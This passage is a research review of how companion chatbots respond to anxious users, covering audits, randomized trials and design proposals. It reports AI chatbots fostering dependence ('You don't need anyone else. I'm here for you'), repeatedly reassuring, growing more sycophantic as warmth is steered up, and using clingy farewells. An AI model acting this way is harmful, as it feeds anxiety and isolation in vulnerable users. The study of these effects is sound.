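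Wang's test is closer than SIM-VAIL to the clinicians' worry, and its results support their claim that chatbots readily reassure people, at least the first time. SIM-VAIL is better evidence on whether a chatbot will do something plainly dangerous in a long conversation. Anxious users seem to be at less risk of that than users with psychosis or mania.

### Replies from companion apps

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika itself rather than the kind of model it might run on. They created nine simulated people, including a man and a woman with generalised anxiety disorder, and gave them paid accounts in which Replika played a girlfriend or boyfriend. After 40 exchanges of small talk and personal history, each one raised a series of sensitive subjects.

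A language model classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate was 62.5% in scenarios about eating disorders but zero in the four scenarios specific to anxiety, which included catastrophising and doubts about medication. Juneja and Lomidze conclude that Replika generally handles anxiety more safely and tends to reassure people without reinforcing unhealthy behaviour.

A clinician who objects to reassurance would not accept that conclusion, because it depends on counting reassurance as safe. The two anxious personas received 372 replies across all their conversations, including some on other subjects. About 90% of the replies supported or mirrored what the persona had written, 27 redirected the conversation, and none refused a request or set a boundary. This is roughly what one would expect from a companion that never declines to reassure. The same replies could score perfectly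 for safety here but poorly under Wang's scheme.

Dependence was a clearer problem. In a scenario where the depressed personas were withdrawing from other people, the judge rated nearly half of Replika's replies harmful. In one, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test, Character.AI did worse than Replika overall, with 35.7% of its replies judged harmful.

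Even well-written simulated users may not behave like real ones. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead analysed about 47,000 messages from real conversations. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the messages, and the rest came from a study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks.

The researchers wanted to estimate each chatbot's "response policy", meaning how likely it is to give each type of reply when the user is in a given state. A language model sorted every user message into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within, or asking for help. It sorted the replies into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, expressions of care, and pushback or referral to outside help.

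The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count. If a chatbot answers 100 distressed messages with 40 pieces of advice, 35 questions and 25 expressions of comfort, its policy for distress is 40%, 35% and 25%. Chu and colleagues used a more elaborate method called inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour:

1. It treats the chatbot as if it were choosing replies to earn points, and starts without knowing what earns them.
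2. It uses the conversations to estimate how users' states tend to change after each type of reply.
3. It searches for the points that would make the replies in the transcripts most likely, taking into account what tends to follow each one.
4. It converts those points into a probability for each type of reply.

The points are a mathematical device and don't show what a company trained its chatbot to do. For common situations, the method predicted replies about as well as simple counting. It helped mainly with rare situations, where raw counts can be misleading because they are based on only a few examples.

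When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to offer advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of reply. When users asked for help with a personal problem, all three most often gave practical support.

These figures are not a fair comparison of the products, because the differences may come from the users and settings as much as from the chatbots. The GPT-4.1 users were study participants, while the others had chosen their own companion and which conversations to donate. The Character.AI results combine many characters with different personalities, which may be why they show no clear pattern. The Replika data included only 47 conversations, and a few very long ones contained most of the messages.

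### The fall in follow-up questions

Chu and colleagues could look for change over time only in the GPT-4.1 conversations. Over the four weeks, the share of replies that were follow-up questions fell by about 6 percentage points overall. It fell faster when users were distressed, by an estimated 6.5 points a week when the distress had an outside cause and 8.3 points a week when it came from within.

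GPT-4.1 also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere when their distress came from within. These replies rose from about 1% to only 2.5% of all its replies, though the automated labelling missed many of them. GPT-4.1 rarely challenged what users had written.

The researchers checked whether users had become more or less distressed over the month and found no sign that they had. A second analysis, which counted replies directly and allowed for differences between users, confirmed the fall for distress with an outside cause. For distress with an internal cause, the fall was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The chatbot also stored information from earlier sessions, so it may have asked less because it already had more of what it needed.

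Chu and colleagues regard the fall as a warning, because questions can help distressed people think instead of going over the same worry. Wang would count many of the same questions as a fault, because they keep the user talking. Whether a question helps surely depends on what it asks. Asking the woman how her earlier fears about work turned out may help her recall that they came to nothing, but asking exactly what she wrote in the email gives her a reason to check it again. Wang has a separate label for helping people reason for themselves, but the judge still marked Claude down for asking the person leaving a relationship what their gut told them.

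In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people who had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study, at least when their distress had an outside cause. Replika asked high-scoring users more questions when their distress came from within. The groups were small, and because the researchers combined the three scores, neither result is specific to anxiety.

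None of this shows how a chatbot responds to repeated reassurance seeking. The seven types of reply don't include a separate category for reassurance, and the method uses only the user's latest message, so it treats the woman's third question the same as her first. Chu and colleagues found that they could predict replies noticeably better if they also knew the chatbot's previous reply, so the recent history of a conversation matters.

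### Signs of reliance in users' messages

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied users' messages rather than the chatbots' replies. They coded what 110 adults wrote to Replika or Character.AI in 114 donated conversations, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. These conversations probably overlap with the transcripts that Chu and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

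The researchers searched for 14 behaviours that might signal emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most people who use a companion app as intended would show both the most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and the most frequent, sharing details of their private lives. Messages showing emotional dependence appeared in 16 conversations. In 13, users let the chatbot decide an emotional question, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. This is probably the closest behaviour to reassurance seeking.

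Observable harm was much rarer, appearing in 10.5% of conversations. Nguyen and colleagues counted distress as harm only if it seemed to come from the chatbot or the user's relationship with it, not from other troubles the user described. Negative emotions were the most common kind of harm. In two conversations, users seemed to trust their own judgement less, the same change Armstrong's patient Hailey reported.

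The transcripts are poorly suited to finding a habit that builds up over weeks. Compulsively returning to the chatbot appeared only once, but the typical chat history covered just a few hours among donors whose transcripts had usable timestamps. A few people also accounted for much of the data, and five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed signs of overreliance.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect these behaviours automatically, and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14 on test sets in which one message in five was a true example. The behaviours are far rarer in real conversations. Users claimed that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet their needs in only 16 of about 12,700 messages. If a company interrupted users whenever a detector flagged this claim, and the detector wrongly flagged just 1% of the other messages, the company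 would interrupt users about 127 times by mistake and at most 16 times correctly.

### Newer models and companies' own tests

The models in these studies already have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of them, came out in September, about two months after Wang's thesis. In a summary of its safety work, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, taken from real use and from people deliberately trying to cause failures. The improvement extends to severe cases where the danger is clear only from the wider conversation. OpenAI also says the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

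That is good news for users in danger, but we can infer little from it about reassurance. As with Meta's characters, training a model to avoid unnecessary refusals may even make it less likely to decline the woman's third question.

OpenAI has a more relevant test, a measure of "emotional reliance" that it added to its safety evaluations when it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Another language model grades the replies, and the score depends on how many avoid content that breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A model would presumably fail if it told a lonely user that it was the only friend they needed. But a brief, accurate answer about a curt email would probably pass every time the woman asked, so a high score wouldn't rule out the pattern that worries clinicians.

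Newer models may well do better on both counts, and in SIM-VAIL newer versions generally behaved more safely. But the models Wang tested were recent, including two from OpenAI and Anthropic that were newer than any of those companies' models in SIM-VAIL, and they still gave most people the certainty they wanted. Companies seem to be reducing plainly dangerous replies faster than ordinary reassurance, perhaps because most users and most safety tests treat reassurance as a good answer.

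## Experiments that assign people to use a companion for weeks

Audits can show what a chatbot tends to write to an anxious person, but not how a month of such replies affects that person. To measure the effect, researchers have to randomly assign some people to use a companion and others to do something else. Several teams have run such experiments for three or four weeks. They mostly measured loneliness, attachment or dependence, and when they measured anxiety at all, it was usually as part of a broader score.

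### What random assignment solves and what it misses

It is hard to separate cause from effect in surveys because people choose whether to use a companion. If a computer assigns them at random instead, each group should have a similar number of anxious people. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from what the groups were assigned to do. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. If every group talked to a chatbot, researchers can compare kinds of chatbot but can't tell whether having one was better than having none.

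Trials also have to simplify how people use companions. Several of those below recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so their participants may not have wanted a companion. Participants in most of the trials were asked to talk for five to ten minutes a day. The woman with the email asked her question three times in one night, which a trial with a single scheduled conversation each weekday would not allow.

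Participants in these experiments rarely choose their companion, and choice seems to matter. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. A trial that assigns everyone the same chatbot may therefore underestimate how much it comforts the people who would seek it out, and perhaps how dependent on it they become. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had chosen it at first.

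### A dial for relationship-seeking

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most detailed trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with different participants, as a drug trial varies the dose.

They controlled the dose with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of those layers to push the replies towards a particular trait. If *h* is the model's own list at that layer and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues with *h* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 adds the whole vector, and −0.5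 subtracts half of it.

To find the vector, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair inviting a personal bond and the other avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta whose inner workings anyone can modify.

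Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can persuade a chatbot to depart from them. When simulated users asked a model with written instructions to act like a close friend, or more like a tool, its behaviour shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's behaviour barely changed. Participants in the trial therefore probably experienced the chatbot behaviour they were assigned.

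The trial used five levels of chatbot warmth: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At the warm end, the chatbot expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.3 on this scale. In separate tests over a slightly wider range, sycophancy scores also rose with warmth, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, so some of the effects below may come from the chatbot agreeing with users rather than offering them a relationship.

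The main experiment enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In a second experiment, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within either one.

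### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure people get from it) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two normally go together, but people with an addiction may enjoy something less while wanting it more. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of this pattern.

The researchers measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares people who had the two warm settings with those who had the two cold ones.

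| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference between warm and cold settings |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Relied on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

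Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the chatbot seemed overfamiliar. A company that kept adjusting a companion until users liked it best would therefore end up near the setting that also made them most attached, and current models are already close to that setting.

People's preference for the warm chatbots also shrank over time. In the first conversation, they rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. They had tired a little of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that tests its models in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will value warmth a month later.

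The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more over time is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week in every group, slightly faster with the warmer chatbots, while participants felt less understood. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, which could sadden even people who weren't dependent on it. The six-point difference between warm and cold settings is more convincing, because everyone faced the same loss.

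The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but did not change their pay. About 44% said goodbye. They had reported an average sadness of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left at once, which suggests that the goodbyes were more than a courtesy.

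Overall, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest at the moderately warm setting but also fairly high at the coldest. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming.

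They express the effect of warmth on this last group as a "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. The number was 23, so for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, or about 4 more per 100. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number was 11, or about 9 more per 100.

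The sorting behind these figures depended mainly on the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose sadness rose slightly while their interest declined would count, even if they never lost control of their use or suffered any harm. The result does suggest that a warm manner combined with personal conversation, which is roughly what a companion offers, makes the mismatch more common, but it doesn't show that 23% of users become dependent.

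### Effects on psychological health

Before and after the month, participants also answered standard questions about anxiety, depression, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Because the answers overlapped a good deal, the researchers combined them into an emotional health score, which mostly reflected anxiety, depression and well-being, and a social health score, which mostly reflected loneliness and connection.

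People who used the warm chatbots ended the month with about the same emotional and social health as people who used the cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Whether the chatbot had a memory made no difference to either outcome. People's mood right after a conversation was 2.5 points out of 100 better with the warm chatbots, but this benefit shrank over the month.

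People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking to a chatbot about feelings for a month does no direct harm but takes time that could have gone to something more useful. This explanation is tentative because it depends on comparing the two experiments.

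These results give little evidence for the views of either the clinicians or the supporters of companions. Relief from one conversation did not build into the better health that supporters might have hoped for, and warmth did not make people noticeably more anxious or depressed. But the trial tested only relationship-seeking, not the constant availability that clinicians object to most, because everyone had the same few minutes of access each weekday.

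### Voices, topics and time in the ChatGPT trial

In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned people to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history had shaped technology.

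The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences); anxiety was not one of them.

With talking time held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and showed less problematic use. If more humanlike chatbots were more addictive, one might expect the opposite. But the text version may have been the more emotional companion. By automated count, 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people disclosed more about themselves when typing. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but slightly less dependent.

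All these differences were small. The largest, in dependence with the engaging voice, was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. There was also little dependence to reduce, since the average after the first week was 1.45.

Holding talking time constant creates another problem, because the voices affected how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Suppose a mildly lonely man talks to the engaging voice for six minutes but would have typed for only four. The analysis then compares him with people who chose to type for six minutes, and who may have been lonelier to begin with. This could make voice look better than it is. Random assignment supports a simple comparison of the three versions, but the groups may no longer be alike once researchers adjust for something that happened after assignment.

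Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial's findings about longer use don't come from random assignment. The best known is that people who talked for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent. These people also saw other people less and scored higher for problematic use, and the advantages of voice disappeared with heavy use.

Participants' loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did the time they spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

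Shi and colleagues later analysed the same 981 people and found that their preferences for discussing personal matters had shifted away from people and towards an AI, but only when their conversations turned personal. Yet personal topics had been associated with less emotional dependence. People can apparently come to prefer a chatbot for certain conversations without becoming more distressed when they can't use it.

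### A companion against word games

An experiment can show whether having a companion matters at all only if it includes a comparison group without one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone on a phone or computer, so the comparison isolates the effect of companionship fairly well.

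Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broad measure of satisfaction with relationships and social life. This is limited evidence of safety, because a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or larger, and most effects in this field are much smaller.

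One difference was that the Replika group expressed more desire for someone to talk to, for support and for company after one week and again after two. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged about 1.9, compared with 1.5 among the people playing word games. The gap had disappeared by day 21. Chatting to Replika did not seem to satisfy these desires. It may have made people more interested in company, which would be welcome, or reminded them of what they lacked.

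The researchers also looked separately at 31 Replika users they classed as vulnerable because they were lonelier, more neurotic, lower in self-esteem and social health, and reported more mental health conditions. These users did not report a greater effect of the chatbot on their social lives than the other 47 users did. This comparison is one of the few attempts in these trials to examine people at higher risk, but the group was very small, and the question was about their relationships rather than their anxiety.

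Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they had continued their assigned activity. By this measure, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Of the 65 who replied in each group, 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games and 14 (22%) had kept talking to Replika.

The result is good evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion will be hooked. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because regular use isn't the same as dependence. Many people do a crossword every morning and would hardly miss it. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion. Six of the 65 were still talking to Replika a month later, and whether those six were lonely, anxious or simply enjoying themselves matters more to this debate than what the other 59 did.

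A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, randomly assigned 149 people either to use a chatbot socially and emotionally every day or to carry on as normal. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Agreement, human company and time away

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot sided with the user. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either were assigned no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so this trial comes closer than the British one to isolating the effect of agreement.

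People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one did, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. They became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers think the chatbot raised people's standards for their friends.

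The trial also measured how certain people were of their views, which bears on reassurance. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic chatbot left them no more certain, although people in a separate experiment with a single conversation said it gave them more certainty than the neutral one. Feeling understood, rather than certainty, explained the trial participants' growing preference for AI. People with an anxiety disorder may respond differently, but the trial did not report results for anxiety.

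In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it knew anything about them. This agrees with the mostly null results for memory in the British trial, though five days is too short to show much about dependence.

A companion may reduce loneliness less than a person does over time, even if it matches a stranger in a 15-minute experiment. De Freitas describes a trial in which daily texting with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly face to face beforehand, but the result is still a reason not to rely on such short experiments.

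A wellness app has produced better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which students used Flourish, the app that showed no manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Loneliness declined over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with the app. The researchers averaged anxious feelings with depression and anger into a single score for negative mood, which could hide a change in anxiety alone. Flourish is also designed to improve well-being, so its success doesn't show that a companion designed to provide company would do the same. Among the trials in this debate, the one with Therabot, a treatment, still gives the clearest separate result for symptoms of an anxiety disorder.

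*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of stopping AI use. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but the longer break had no significant effect on their emotional state.

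Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so this was not a trial of companions, but it is relevant because it removed something always available. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, and those small requests may have led to conversation. If the woman's chatbot had been blocked that night, she might have mentioned the email to a colleague the next day.

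The trial has some weaknesses. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), although an analysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for 14 days may have expected to feel less lonely. The researchers accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

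### How the trials compare

| Trial | What varied | Duration | Main outcomes | Effect | Anxiety and anxious people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | 4 weeks | Liking, attachment, emotional and social health | Warmth increased attachment; no effect on health | Anxiety combined with depression and well-being; no separate results for anxious people |
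| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, topic | 4 weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Small differences, mostly in favour of voice | Anxiety not a main outcome; no separate results |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health, later use | No difference in loneliness or social health; word games more habit-forming | Anxiety not a main outcome; separate results for a broader "vulnerable" group |
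| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 3 weeks | Where people seek advice, satisfaction with social life | Sycophancy shifted preference towards AI and slightly lowered satisfaction | Anxiety not a main outcome; no separate results |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Wellness app or no app | Within one semester | Mood, loneliness, well-being | Loneliness fell faster with the app | Anxiety combined with depression and anger |
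| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks, plus follow-up | Loneliness, social contact, emotional state | Less loneliness and more contact without AI; no effect on emotional state | No separate results |

The trials' most consistent finding is that warmth and flattery made people feel closer to a chatbot or more inclined to turn to it. Neither measurably improved their wider lives. The findings on loneliness are mixed, and the effects are small in either direction. The trials of companions provide almost no evidence about anxiety disorders.

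### What an average near zero can hide

Most of these results are averages, and an average can stay the same while some people get much worse. Suppose, in an invented trial, 1,000 people use a companion for a month and complete the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire. 900 of them enjoy its company, and their scores fall by half a point. The other 100 start asking it for reassurance every night, and their scores rise by 4.5 points. The average change is (900 × −0.5 + 100 × 4.5) ÷ 1,000, which is zero. But someone in the second group who began at 8, with mild symptoms, would finish at 12.5, with moderate ones.

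Harm to a few users can be hard to detect in an average even if no one else benefits. If 20 people in 1,000 got worse by 5 points and the rest stayed the same, the average would worsen by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of about 4 points, that is an effect of 0.025 standard deviations. An effect that small would be well within the British trial's margin of error for emotional health, even though 2% of a companion's users could be a very large number of people.

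Analyzing anxious people separately would help, but even a big trial may include too few of them. If a tenth of the 2,028 people in the British trial had been very anxious, about 80 of them would have had warm chatbots and 80 cold ones. That is roughly the size of the whole word-games trial, and it would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation or more.

Researchers could use data they already have to look for signs that a companion helps some people and harms others. If it does, the companion users' scores should be more spread out than the control group's, even if the two averages are identical. A wider spread would not show who was harmed, but it would be a reason to doubt that an average showing no harm holds for everyone.

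## Ways to keep a companion supportive without feeding anxiety

A companion chatbot could be kind to a woman worried about her job at two in the morning without telling her for a third time that it is safe. Clinicians who worry about the reassurance cycle and people who value companions might both welcome this, but they disagree about whether it would work. That depends on whether users mainly want warmth or certainty. A companion can comfort someone who wants warmth without offering certainty, but an anxious user who wants certainty may feel rejected by even a gentle refusal and may ask elsewhere.

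Two earlier findings support the more hopeful view. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, warmth seemed to explain why a companion relieved loneliness. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's growing preference for AI came from feeling understood, not from feeling more certain. But neither team studied people with anxiety disorders, who may want certainty much more than the average participant does.

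### What clinicians do instead of reassuring

A therapist who declines to reassure a patient still acknowledges his distress, so that he doesn't feel dismissed. She points out the pattern, perhaps by saying that he has asked the same thing twice today and nothing has changed since. She asks what he thinks, or what he would do if nobody could answer, so that he makes the judgement himself. Then she helps him wait, for example by agreeing that he will leave the question until after dinner and see how he feels. Parents in the SPACE programme learn to respond in much the same way.

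Zaboski and colleagues have adapted this approach for patients with OCD who seek reassurance from chatbots. The patient first records what prompted each question, what they asked and how they felt afterwards. The record may show them that they are asking more questions and getting less relief. They then work through steps of increasing difficulty. At first they may ask a question only once, without following it up or rephrasing it for a firmer answer. Later they make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, then without consulting it, and eventually do the same with bigger decisions. After each step they review whether the feared event happened and whether they could bear the distress.

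The plan still allows useful help, because a patient who can no longer use a chatbot to draft an email has a new problem. To tell help from reassurance, Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone planning a therapy exercise with a chatbot stops when the exercise is planned, whereas someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. They also ask whether the doubt remains afterwards, whether the person can later manage without the chatbot, and whether the use follows a plan agreed with a clinician.

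These strategies extend well-established treatment, but nobody has tested them on chatbot use. They also depend on a patient who wants to change and who sees a therapist regularly. A companion would have to do some of the therapist's work alone, with a user who may only want an answer.

### Three replies to the same question

In another invented example, Marcus has had a dull headache for two days. At eight in the evening he asks his companion whether it could be a brain tumour. The companion tells him that such headaches usually have ordinary causes, lists the warning signs that need urgent care, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain continues. He asks again at nine and at half past ten, with no new symptoms. The companion could answer the third question in any of these ways.

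| Reply | What Marcus is likely to learn |
|---|---|
| Full reassurance: "It's not a tumour. You've had a stressful week and this is just tension. You're completely fine." | Asking makes the fear go away, so he should ask again when it returns |
| Flat refusal: "I can't discuss this any further." | His fear is unwelcome, or the companion is keeping something from him |
| Support without certainty: "You sound really frightened. You've asked this twice tonight and nothing has changed, so I don't think another answer would help for long. What would you like to do about it tomorrow? Until then, I'm happy to talk about something else." | He can be frightened, go without an answer and still get through the evening |

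The full reassurance also goes beyond what a chatbot can know, and it could lead Marcus to ignore a headache that a doctor should see. The flat refusal contains no false claim, but it may leave Marcus more frightened, as refusals did the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed. He could also open a new conversation and ask again.

The supportive reply also carries two risks. When a companion calmly offers to change the subject, the user may take the offer as reassurance that he is probably fine. He may also decide that he got through the evening only because the companion kept him company. Clinicians would probably accept both risks, because he still has to leave the question open.

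That reply works only if the companion sticks to it. If Marcus rephrases the question four times and the companion gives in on the fifth, he learns to persist. Code & Cure's *Should A Chatbot Ever Refuse To Reassure You*, a podcast episode by a physician and an AI researcher, describes a chatbot giving in. The physician told Google's Gemini that she was nervous about germs and wasn't sure about taking the subway to a show. It first helped her weigh the risks and mentioned the downside of staying at home. When she said she didn't think she should go, it told her that changing her mind was fine and suggested something closer to home. This was one informal conversation, and the advice would suit many people, but a therapist treating a fear of germs would have encouraged her to go.

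The supportive reply would also have been dangerous if Marcus had reported a new symptom. If he had written at half past ten that his left arm felt weak, the companion should have told him to get emergency help at once.

### Changes to how companions work

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own. Because direct evidence is scarce, the proposals below rest mostly on reasoning and indirect evidence.

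Detecting repeated questions would address the clinicians' complaint most directly. The model already has access to questions from earlier in a conversation, and the software could keep a note of questions from previous conversations. The physician on the podcast suggests flagging recurring themes, as a parent might notice them. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest software that checks each reply for early signs of trouble and rewrites a worrying one before the user sees it. In their audit, rewriting one bad reply helped a little, but the users were simulated. They also warn that fixing one risk may worsen another, since a more empathetic chatbot might cause fewer obvious harms but encourage more dependence.

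A pause would restore some of the delay that friends impose unintentionally. A companion might tell Marcus it will return to his headache in the morning, while staying available to talk about other things. Zaboski and colleagues recommend that patients practise longer and longer delays, but a delay chosen with a therapist may feel very different from one imposed by an app. The closest test, Chai's, used delays of only a second or two and didn't measure anxiety. Any pause should probably be predictable, because an unpredictable wait for relief could strengthen the urge to ask.

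JCOTS proposes break reminders every two hours for all users. These might help someone who loses whole evenings to a companion, but they wouldn't reach someone like the woman, whose three questions took only a few minutes. JCOTS also proposes a summary of use at the end of each session. This could be more useful to an anxious person if it counted visits as well as minutes, since someone might not realise they had opened the app nine times in a night.

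Limits on clingy messages have better experimental support. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people would leave sooner without these messages, but not that anyone would become less anxious or dependent. JCOTS would ban designs that make leaving harder than staying, and would let users choose whether their chatbot asks follow-up questions. A ban on all unprompted messages would go too far, because a companion that asked the woman the next evening how her manager had behaved would help her notice that the disaster she feared hadn't happened.

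Companions could also point users towards other people. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that people see more of others when they give up AI, but a chatbot's suggestion is a much weaker push than a blocked website. It can also backfire when the user is seeking reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues expect blocked questions to move to search engines, forums or relatives. If the companion tells Marcus to ask his sister about the headache, he may take his fourth question to her. It would do better to suggest that he see her for company.

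A less intimate persona would probably reduce attachment, but the British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little reason to expect better emotional health. JCOTS suggests making the less humanlike version the default and letting users with an account choose a more intimate one. That respects people's choices, although the most isolated users might be the most likely to switch to the intimate version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training chatbots to disagree warmly, which is more appealing because users wouldn't lose the comfort they get from the chatbot.

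Users can set some limits themselves by giving a chatbot standing instructions, which many chatbots accept. A patient can ask it not to give reassurance, or to refer them to their therapist when they repeat a question. Zaboski and colleagues see several weaknesses in this approach. Models don't always follow such instructions, and a distressed person can open a new session without them. Free versions may lack the necessary settings. Testing whether the instructions still work can also become a compulsion, much as Armstrong's patient Hailey began to check whether ChatGPT's bluntness was sincere.

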